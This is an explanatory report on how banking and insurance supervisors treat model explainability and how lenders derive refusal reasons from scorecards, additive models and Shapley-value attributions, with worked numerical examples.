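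In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

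On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the term the US government adopted for AI by executive order in September. The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and covers their use in credit decisions. It suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

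The OCC's supervisory framework lists explainability as one of many factors a bank could consider when it rates a system, along with the reversibility of decisions and the sensitivity of the data. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also notes that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but it sets no new expectations for banks. An examiner may ask a bank how it would explain a refusal, but the framework doesn't define what counts as an adequate answer.

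### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, is more explicit. Its model risk principles of May 2023 took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. They describe explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Documentation made up of equations would do little to meet that description, even if the bank's statisticians could follow it.

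The PRA also lists lack of explainability as a factor in model complexity, so a bank has to consider it when rating a model. The American texts do not state this explicitly, so examiners have to infer it. In its principles, the PRA also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and to communicate them to its users.

In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) circulated a draft of its Guideline E-23 in November 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues single out the draft because it called for validators to check that the people with a stake in a model could understand it. A model could therefore fail validation for being too hard to understand, whereas SR 26-2 offers understanding as one of several ways to test a model. The final guideline, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly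 treats AI methods as models.

In earlier joint work, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, suggested that the level of explanation should depend on what needs explaining, who wants to know, how important the use is and how complex the model is. These factors can call for different levels of detail, so a complex fraud model might need a detailed explanation for validators but only a short one for customers.

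Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents as well as older models. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls, including explainability, in proportion to the risk.

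The MAS already had voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which deal more directly with customers. Under these principles, firms should give people a way to enquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. The MAS has therefore done more than the other supervisors discussed here to connect a firm's own understanding of a model with what the firm can tell a customer, although it did so in a separate document.

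### Models that set a bank's capital

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Large banks can get permission to use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they need. Lower estimates mean the bank needs less capital, which gives it a reason to prefer optimistic models. A bank needs a supervisor's permission to use a model that sets its capital, but normally not to use a new model for lending decisions.

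The international standards require such a model to be conceptually sound, suited to its purpose and good at predicting. They make the board and senior managers responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of its results. A bank must also use the estimates in its everyday credit approval and risk management, so it can't show the supervisor one model and run its business on another. The stricter standard can therefore affect models that help decide whether an ordinary applicant gets a loan.

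EU law adds that the estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite two Dutch supervisors, who warned that AI models may fail this requirement because their results are sometimes unintuitive but more accurate than those of traditional models. For example, a model might find that borrowers with two credit cards default less often than borrowers with one or three. Even if the finding holds up year after year, the bank may still have to drop it or find a reason for it. Dropping it sacrifices some accuracy, but the argument for doing so is that a pattern nobody can explain may disappear in a recession, when the bank most needs its capital.

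The standard allows machine learning. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate capital for credit risk. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

Supervisors also limit the damage that a badly understood model can do. The latest Basel rules bar banks from using the most advanced methods for some types of risk. They also set an output floor, which protects depositors equally whether or not anyone can explain the bank's models. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure from which regulators calculate required capital, cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the result under the standard method. Suppose the standard method gives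 €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The floor raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion, so at a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

Insurers in the EU can also calculate capital with their own models if their supervisor approves. They too must document and validate the model and show that they use it to run the business.

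### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers, such as banks and insurers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

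Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An underwriter who sees only the number 52 and a red light can reverse the result, but she has no basis for deciding when to.

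Neither article directly entitles the customer to anything or specifies a method of explanation. The words "where applicable" also allow for a system that can provide little information about its own output. Both articles start to apply in December 2027, as do the other requirements for credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing. A bank that builds its own credit model will be both provider and deployer, so it will in effect write the instructions for its own staff.

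Banks worried that these duties would clash with the capital and governance rules they already follow. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for the EU's banks, published a comparison of the act's requirements for credit scoring with banking and payments law. The authority found no significant contradictions, but said combining the two might take banks some effort.

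Even when two rules are compatible, complying with one doesn't necessarily mean complying with the other. The AI Act lets banks meet some duties, such as a deployer's duty to monitor a system, by following existing rules on internal governance, but Articles 13 and 14 contain no such provision. A validation report written to show that a model predicts defaults accurately may help with Article 13, but an underwriter probably won't learn from it how to recognise a case that the model has got wrong.

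### Models the firm did not build

Many firms buy their models, and the seller may refuse to reveal the code, the training data or the method. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Forty-six per cent reported only a partial understanding, largely because of third-party models, and 34 per cent claimed a complete one. The question covered all their AI, including tools that have no part in decisions about customers, so the results don't show how well lenders understand their credit models in particular. The firms were also judging themselves, though they had little reason to understate how much they understood.

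Guidelines differ on what a firm should do if it can't inspect the workings of a model it bought. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a firm must treat a third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. EU insurers that calculate capital with a bought model must meet every requirement that would apply to a model they built themselves. SR 26-2 describes understanding a vendor model's design and conceptual soundness as sound practice, while noting that vendors keep some information secret.

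The 2011 American guidance suggested that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for vendor models. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input, such as income, and records how the score changes. The bank can do this without the vendor's code, but it gets harder when inputs interact. A model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs, and a test that changes one input at a time could miss a large penalty that applies only when two inputs have certain values together.

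American banks may soon have new guidance on dealing with suppliers in general. The agencies published a draft in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

Whatever the final version says, a lender that buys a credit model will still have to find out which factors counted most against each applicant it refuses, which benchmarking cannot show.

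## Can a model be simple enough to explain itself?

A bank could avoid much of this work by choosing a model that its staff can read. Lenders have long done this with scorecards, and insurers with generalised linear models. Newer methods fit the data more closely and still produce models that people can follow.

### How a lender builds a scorecard

Most scorecards start as a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted inputs to predict the odds of an outcome. If *q* is the probability that a borrower repays, then

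ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Each coefficient β is the change in the log odds when its input *x* rises by one. In this plain form, going from 10 to 20 per cent of a card's limit counts exactly as much as going from 80 to 90 per cent. Lenders get round this by sorting each input's values into groups and replacing the raw value with the group's weight of evidence. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, define it as

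weight of evidence = ln(share of all good borrowers who are in the group / share of all defaulters who are in the group).

A positive value marks a safer group. Some lenders turn the fraction upside down, so a reader has to check which sign means danger.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted:

| Share of card limit used | Repaid | Defaulted | Weight of evidence | Points |
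|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 1,800 | 50 | ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39 | 59 |
| 10–50% | 3,600 | 350 | ln(0.40 / 0.35) = 0.13 | 28 |
| Over 50% | 3,600 | 600 | ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 | 15 |

The bank then fits the regression to these values instead of the raw percentages. Suppose the coefficient for card use is 0.85. It is below 1 because card use and payment record contain some of the same information.

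To turn log odds into points, the bank decides how many points should double the odds of repayment. If it picks 20, one unit of log odds is worth 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9 points, and

points = 25 + 28.9 × 0.85 × weight of evidence.

The 25 is this characteristic's share of a constant that keeps the points positive.

Every applicant in a group gets the same points, whatever the rest of her file looks like. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of someone using 85 per cent of her credit limit. Her weight of evidence is the same whether she has a clean fifteen-year history or a two-year history with recent late payments. This limits how closely the scorecard can fit the data.

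### The same points, different reasons

Suppose an applicant earns 15 points for card utilisation, 30 for her payment record and 20 for the length of her credit history. Her total is 65 and the pass mark is 105. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repaying, so her odds are a quarter of those at the pass mark.

| | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
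|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 15 | 40 | 25 | 28 | 13 |
| Payment record | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 24 | 4 |

Her main problem is utilisation if the bank compares her with applicants who just pass, but her payment record if it compares her with all applicants. Regulation B's commentary accepts both comparisons, so the bank must choose one before it can use the scorecard to identify the reasons for her denial. With three characteristics, the choice only changes their order. If the scorecard had twelve characteristics and the letter had room for four reasons, the choice could determine whether she is told about a particular problem.

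Even among people who narrowly pass, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a rejection. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files, scored them with boosted trees and looked at a rejected applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and used 53 per cent of her credit limit. The delinquency counted most when they compared her with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. Her card debt counted most when they compared her with those whose payment histories were more like hers, who used 27 per cent of their limits on average.

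### Short trees and long ones

A short decision tree is also easy to read. For example, a tree might refuse an applicant who has missed a payment this year and uses more than half her card limit, and those two facts are the reasons for the refusal. But such a tree treats someone at 49 per cent of her limit quite differently from someone at 51 per cent, and a tree that asks each applicant three yes-or-no questions can give at most eight different predictions.

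Adding questions makes the tree more precise and harder to check. With ten questions in a row, it can have 1,024 endings. An applicant still follows only ten answers, but a validator would have to look at every ending. According to *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), lists of rules and additive models also become harder to follow as they grow.

If every tree in a boosted model splits only once, the model can be written as a table of points, called a scorecard. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses this to learn scorecards directly, and reports that in many cases they are only slightly less accurate than opaque boosted models.

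### From points to curves

Insurers use generalised linear models for pricing, a family that includes logistic regression. For insurance costs, the sum usually gives the logarithm of the expected cost, so the factors in an insurer's table multiply. A factor of 1.30 for drivers under 25 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.26. Insurers often model how many claims a driver will make separately from how much each will cost. If a driver is expected to make 0.08 claims a year at $2,500 each, the expected annual cost is $200.

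A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *g* is the log odds for loan defaults or the logarithm for insurance costs. To work out a prediction by hand, a person reads one value off each curve and adds up the values.

An explainable boosting machine learns these curves with boosted trees. The program fits a small tree to one input, updates the remaining errors and moves on to the next input, repeating the cycle often thousands of times. Each step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. Because each tree uses a single input, all the trees for driver age add up to one curve.

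*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) fits such a model to French claims. The predicted cost of a claim falls as young drivers get older, is fairly flat from 40 to 50 and from 60 to 70, and then rises. An actuary can examine this curve and dispute it if it looks wrong.

The model can also include pairwise terms, *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), which the software draws as heat maps. In the French data, one of these terms raises the predicted cost for very young drivers of very old cars. But pairwise terms can be confusing. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. Their pairwise term for income and loan size made well-paid people with small loans look riskier than badly paid people with large ones, although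 the separate curves for the two variables both made sense.

A pairwise term is a correction to the sum of two curves, so it can look absurd on its own even if the total is reasonable. Krúpová and colleagues add that there is no unique way to divide an effect between the curves and the pairwise term. A lender that has to give reasons would therefore need a rule for how much of the correction to attribute to income and how much to loan size. It may be easier to leave these terms out. In the Lending Club data, nine of them improved Schwartz and colleagues' accuracy measures by at most 0.4 per cent. Most of the inputs could be dropped too, since using more than ten of the 87 brought no substantial improvement.

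### Making sure that missed payments never help

A curve learned from data can slope the wrong way where there are few records. Suppose 25 per cent of borrowers with four missed payments default, and the true rate for those with five is 30 per cent, but the bank has records of only 40 borrowers with five. About one time in nine, the default rate observed among those 40 will be 20 per cent or less by chance. A flexible model could then predict a lower risk of default after five missed payments than after four.

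A monotonic constraint keeps the predicted risk from falling as an input rises and the others stay the same. Without one, a bank might refuse an applicant with four missed payments and accept an otherwise identical applicant with five. The refusal letter might give "number of missed payments" as a reason, although the bank would have accepted the applicant with one more. Software for explainable boosting can apply the constraint during training or adjust the curve afterwards, and common programs for boosted trees also offer it.

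The constraint guarantees one fact about the 500 boosted trees that a validator would otherwise have to test, though it does not make the trees readable. It does harm if the true relationship changes direction, as it does for driver age. Sudjianto and Burakov designed a less obvious case into their simulation, where moderate card use lowers the risk of some people with very new credit files. A lender that required predicted risk never to fall as card use rises would prevent its model from learning this.

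### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued for using interpretable models rather than relying on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, she reasoned, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, who cannot tell that it is wrong.

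Rudin also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She found that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on properly prepared tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit files. She argued on theoretical grounds that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be interpretable. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and Rudin accepted that finding such a model can take more computing and expertise. She suggested that firms also like opaque models because they can sell them as trade secrets. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

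Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) argues that even a linear model may be no easier to understand than a neural network if it has very many inputs or heavily processed ones. This objection does not apply to a scorecard with twelve familiar characteristics, but it may apply to an additive model with 87 curves.

Readable models may also fail to help people catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people a model's estimates of apartment prices. Seeing the model's short formula helped participants predict its output but made them worse at noticing large errors on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were members of the public making quick judgements, so the result may not apply to a bank's validators, who have weeks to review a model. It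 is more worrying for loan officers, who may have to decide quickly when they have a queue of applications.

Rudin's rule also does not settle what to do if the opaque model is slightly better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may eventually have to accept some trade-off between explainability and performance. How often regulators will face that trade-off depends on the size of the accuracy gap.

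### How large the accuracy gap is

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 had the best average score, 0.764, ahead of the boosted-tree program CatBoost at 0.750. TabPFN-3 is a neural network with no points or curves to read. It was pretrained on a large collection of other tables and predicts defaults from a bank's past loans without further training.

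*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study from the non-profit FinRegLab, used records of about 425,000 American borrowers. The table shows its results alongside those of three other comparisons.

| Comparison | Data | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baesens and colleagues | Six data sets, 15% default rate | 0.716 | not tested | 0.770 |
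| Kanziga and colleagues | Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | not tested | 0.775 |
| Zhao and Cochran | American credit bureau data | 0.865 | not tested | 0.883 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |

Boosted trees beat logistic regression every time, by between 0.004 and 0.056. Part of the variation comes from how much care went into each model. Baesens and colleagues did not group numerical inputs as a scorecard developer would, so their figure probably understates what a good scorecard can do. Kanziga and colleagues did use weight of evidence, but their regression still trailed by 0.056 on the Taiwanese data. Zhao and Cochran came closest to a bank's usual practice, with separate scorecards for five types of borrower, and found a gap of 0.018. Schwartz and colleagues did little tuning, so their boosted trees could probably have done better.

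The gap also depends on how many defaults are in the data. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters until only 0.25 per cent of borrowers defaulted, CatBoost's AUC fell to 0.683, below logistic regression's 0.689, while TabPFN-3 still scored 0.718. AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. Across the 14 data sets, logistic regression's average predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, whereas TabPFN-3's was 1.4 points too low. A bank would have to correct TabPFN-3's predictions before using them to set interest rates.

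Three of the four comparisons leave out explainable boosting, which is probably the strongest readable model. They therefore measure the gain over logistic regression, which may overstate what a lender gains by giving up readability. On the Lending Club loans, explainable boosting did slightly better than boosted trees.

Explainable boosting also predicted about as well as boosted trees in car insurance. Krúpová and colleagues measured prediction error by deviance, where lower is better. For the cost of a claim, the generalised linear model scored 0.7364, boosted trees 0.7332 and explainable boosting with pairwise terms 0.7318. Predicting the same average cost for everyone would score 0.8029, so the best model removed only about 9 per cent of the error. For the number of claims, the three models were within 0.1 per cent of each other. However, the researchers had used explainable boosting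 to choose the linear model's groups, so an ordinary linear model might do worse. Each model also had only eight inputs, which left the boosted trees few combinations to use.

Lenders could combine a readable model with an opaque one. Kanziga and colleagues added a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression, and calculated how much of each prediction came from the readable part. The combined model matched boosted trees on the Taiwanese data, but its predictions were not equally explainable for everyone. When it predicted who had a bank account in a survey of four East African countries, the share of people for whom the opaque correction made up more than 30 per cent of the prediction was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than urban people. It was 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among the rest. Some of this may be arithmetic, because a correction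 of a given size makes up a larger share of the prediction when the regression's own estimate is low. A lender using such a model would still find it harder to give good reasons to the people who already have the least access to banks.

### What a small gap is worth

Zhao and Cochran estimated what a difference of only 0.018 in AUC could mean for a lender that accepts anyone whose predicted risk is 3 per cent or less. The lender would approve 65.2 per cent of applicants with logistic regression and 67.7 per cent with boosted trees. With boosted trees, it would also approve at least 9 per cent fewer of the people who went on to default.

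For a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, that is 2,500 more loans. If each earns $200, an invented figure, the lender earns an extra $500,000 before counting the avoided defaults. A lender with 2,000 applicants would make 50 more loans and earn an extra $10,000, which would not pay for much extra validation. The case for a complex model is therefore much stronger at a large bank than at a small credit union.

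For lenders that accept more risk, with limits of 5 and 7 per cent, the gain in approvals shrank or became a loss, while the percentage reduction in approved defaulters grew. These lenders would still benefit, but fewer people might get loans.

These estimates probably favour the complex model. Zhao and Cochran, whose study JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded, let the boosted trees use almost any input, while many banks restrict the inputs such models can use. They also tested the models on loans from the same period as the training data, so the results do not show which model would predict better in a recession. They did not test explainable boosting, so nobody knows how much of the 2.5 points a readable model could have gained.

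An insurer loses money when a rival's model predicts costs more accurately. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers cost it $400 a year and half cost $600, but its model can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $500. If a rival charges $400 and $600, the cheaper drivers will leave, and the insurer will lose $100 a year on each driver who stays. The differences between the French models were far smaller than this, and an insurer with that data could have used a readable model and still had the most accurate prediction of what a claim would cost.

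## How are reasons worked out from a complex model?

A lender that uses a model of 500 boosted trees needs an attribution to work out its reasons, because the model has no table of points to read them from. An attribution splits one applicant's prediction into an amount for each input, so the lender can rank the inputs as it would rank shortfalls on a scorecard. The inputs act together, so the lender has to decide how to divide their joint effect among them.

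### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose a model calculates

risk = 10 + 20*U* + 10*M* + 30*UM*,

where *U* is 1 if the applicant has high card utilisation and *M* is 1 if she recently missed a payment. Each is 0 otherwise. An applicant with both problems scores 70 and an applicant with neither scores 10, so the explanation has to divide 60 points.

The calculation starts from an applicant with neither problem and adds the problems one at a time. If high utilisation comes first, it adds 20 points and the missed payment adds 40. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 10 points and high utilisation adds 50. Neither order is more correct, so the obvious compromise is to average the two results, which gives utilisation 35 points and the missed payment 25. Each gets the points it adds on its own, plus half of the 30 points that arise only when both are present.

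This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

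Shapley values have four useful properties. They add up to the difference being explained. An input that never affects the result gets zero, and two interchangeable inputs get equal values. If a model is the sum of smaller models, its Shapley values are the sums of the smaller models' values. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

Equal treatment is a separate assumption that doesn't follow from the other properties. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that it did follow and that a shorter list was enough, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that this was a mistake. A method that always adds the missed payment first, and so gives it 10 points and utilisation 50, also satisfies the shorter list. Most people would probably still accept equal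 treatment. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, asked 34 members of the public to divide a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough that raised it only together, an equal split was the most popular answer.

On a scorecard, the order in which characteristics are considered makes no difference, because each one earns the same points whatever else is in the file. A characteristic's Shapley value, measured in lost points, is the comparison group's average points for that characteristic minus the applicant's. Regulation B's commentary uses the same shortfall, so lenders have a good argument that Shapley values are "substantially similar" to the official methods. The argument is weaker for boosted trees, where characteristics can affect the score jointly, because the commentary does not cover how to divide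 a joint effect among them.

### The same applicant, a different first reason

The split of 35 and 25 depends on the reference point, the applicant with whom the lender compares the one it refused. Here are the results for three possible reference applicants:

| Reference applicant | Score | Points for utilisation | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| High utilisation only | 30 | 0 | 40 |
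| Missed payment only | 20 | 50 | 0 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the reasons change depending on whom the applicant is compared with. The main reason is high utilisation if the other person has neither high utilisation nor a missed payment. If the other person's utilisation is also high, the missed payment becomes the main reason and utilisation is no longer listed.

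A lender can also average over a group of reference applicants. If a share *w* of them have high utilisation but no missed payment, and the rest have neither problem, utilisation gets 35(1 − *w*) points and the missed payment gets 25 + 15*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 20 per cent, so the letter would list utilisation first at 19 per cent and the missed payment first at 21 per cent.

### SHAP and boosted trees

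Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, applies Shapley values to predictions. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages over other people's values for that input. It starts from the average prediction for a set of records, rather than the prediction for someone who passed. If those records are all past applicants, this resembles the commentary's comparison with all applicants.

Applying the formula directly is slow because a model with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ sets of inputs to evaluate. Lundberg and Lee proposed a general shortcut, Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the sets and estimates all the Shapley values at once by weighted regression.

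For trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster method, Tree SHAP, that needs no sampling. A tree of depth 10 checks at most ten inputs on the way to any ending, so most of the 100 inputs are irrelevant to that ending. Tree SHAP goes down each branch once and tracks the proportion of all the sets that would reach each ending. Where an input is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went each way. It then adds up the trees' results, which the additive property allows.

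With Tree SHAP, computing time grows with the square of the trees' depth instead of doubling with every extra input. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs. A bank can therefore compute an attribution for every applicant it refuses, so slow computation is no longer a good excuse for giving vague reasons.

### Inputs that move together

Filling gaps with other people's values is unreliable when inputs are correlated. Suppose an applicant owes $9,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and the reference applicant owes $500 on a card with a $2,000 limit. To measure the effect of the limit, the program uses the $2,000 limit but keeps the $9,000 balance. The model then makes a prediction for someone who owes four and a half times her limit. The training data contain few such people, if any, so the prediction may be worthless.

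The program could instead average only over people who resemble the applicant on the inputs it has already filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this version conditional and the other marginal or interventional. The two versions give the same result only when the inputs are independent, and inputs from a credit file rarely are.

The conditional version avoids impossible applicants, but it can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model counts missed payments and ignores a flag for debts in collection, and applicants have the flag exactly when they have missed a payment. The conditional version then gives each input half the credit, because each can be inferred from the other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) includes a similar case, in which an unused input got as much credit as the correlated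 input the model used.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug may want credit spread over everything that carries information. For a rejected borrower, who wants to know about the bank's model, the researchers recommend the interventional version. They tested both versions on a logistic regression of Lending Club loans by setting each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values and recalculating the predicted risk. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

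That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction changes when the input moves to its average. The legal argument for the interventional version is stronger than the experimental one. An American letter may cite only factors that the lender scored, which rules out the collection flag. The conditional version still has other uses. Chen and colleagues suggest it for checking whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that the developers left out.

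Lenders can avoid most impossible combinations by replacing related inputs together. In the card example, the program would swap both the balance and the limit, so the hybrid applicant would owe $500 on a $2,000 limit. The lender then gets one amount for both inputs and has to work out separately which of them to name.

### Probability or log odds?

A lender can attribute to individual factors either the applicant's probability of default or the log odds that many credit models calculate before converting them into a probability. The conversion is not linear, so a factor that doubles the odds of default raises a risk of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, but a risk of 20 per cent to about 33 per cent. On the log-odds scale, the factor adds 0.69 in both cases.

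When the inputs add up on the log-odds scale, the choice of scale can change the order of the reasons only if there are several reference applicants. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent risk and the bank compares her with ten people who passed. Four have a 1 per cent risk and differ from her only in utilisation. The other six have a 5 per cent risk and differ from her only in having no missed payment.

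| Scale | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.4 × 3.75 = 1.50 | 0.6 × 2.10 = 1.26 |
| Probability (percentage points) | 0.4 × 29 = 11.6 | 0.6 × 25 = 15.0 |

Her main reason is either utilisation or the missed payment, depending on whether the prediction is expressed in log-odds or probability. The log-odds scale gives more weight to comparisons with very safe people, because going from 1 to 5 per cent is a large step in log-odds but a small one in probability.

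Log odds are usually the better choice for explaining a credit score, because the model adds up its trees or weights on that scale. A lender that grants loans by comparing a probability with a limit could defend using either log odds or probabilities, but it should not switch between them or leave the choice to its software's default setting. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A bank could reasonably record its reference group, its treatment of correlated inputs and its choice of scale in the model's documentation, where validators can challenge them.

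### A procedure from Wells Fargo

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo designed specifically for refusal letters. The procedure compares the refused applicant with one reference profile that the bank would accept, and divides the difference in their log odds among the model's inputs. It uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), a version of the Shapley value that Sundararajan and Najmi had proposed. Whenever an input is missing, B-Shap fills in the reference profile's value, so it needs no averages over a population. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

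B-Shap needs 2ⁿ predictions for *n* inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. The researchers consider twenty inputs manageable. For models with more, they suggest merging related inputs, which they also recommend when inputs are strongly correlated.

The demonstration used simulated records of 50,000 card customers and a neural network whose predicted risk could only rise with inputs such as overdue accounts. The bank in the example refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 25 per cent. The reference profile set each of the ten inputs at its 75th percentile and had a risk of 1.6 per cent. The table shows each group's share of the gap for two refused applicants.

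| Group of inputs | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Overdue accounts | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Credit enquiries | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilisation | 0.5% | −0.3% |

Before the researchers merged the inputs, three of the four that contributed most to the prediction for the riskier applicant concerned overdue accounts: how many were 30 days late, how many were 60 days late and how much she owed on them. A letter with four reasons would have listed overdue accounts three times.

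The reference profile is harder to defend. On the log-odds scale, the applicant with a 29.4 per cent risk missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure explained the whole gap of 3.24 between her and the reference profile. More than nine-tenths of that gap lay between the approval line and the reference profile, which represents an extremely safe applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a letter explaining why a bank refused someone should use a reference near the approval line. The procedure from Nair and colleagues allows this because it works with any reference. They note that lenders commonly use the best or nearly the best value of each input, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable.

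They also consider using the closest point at which the applicant would have passed, which leads to counterfactual explanations, the subject of the next section. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference profile the applicant's own values for anything she cannot change, such as her age. Those inputs are then assigned zero contribution, and the explanation covers only what she can change. This would be helpful advice but a risky basis for an American notice, which must include the principal reasons even if she cannot change them.

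Dividing joint effects equally can also leave an important factor out of the reasons given to an applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Overdue payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5. B-Shap gives 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a letter with two reasons would name overdue payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower her log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the letter would not prompt her to check it.

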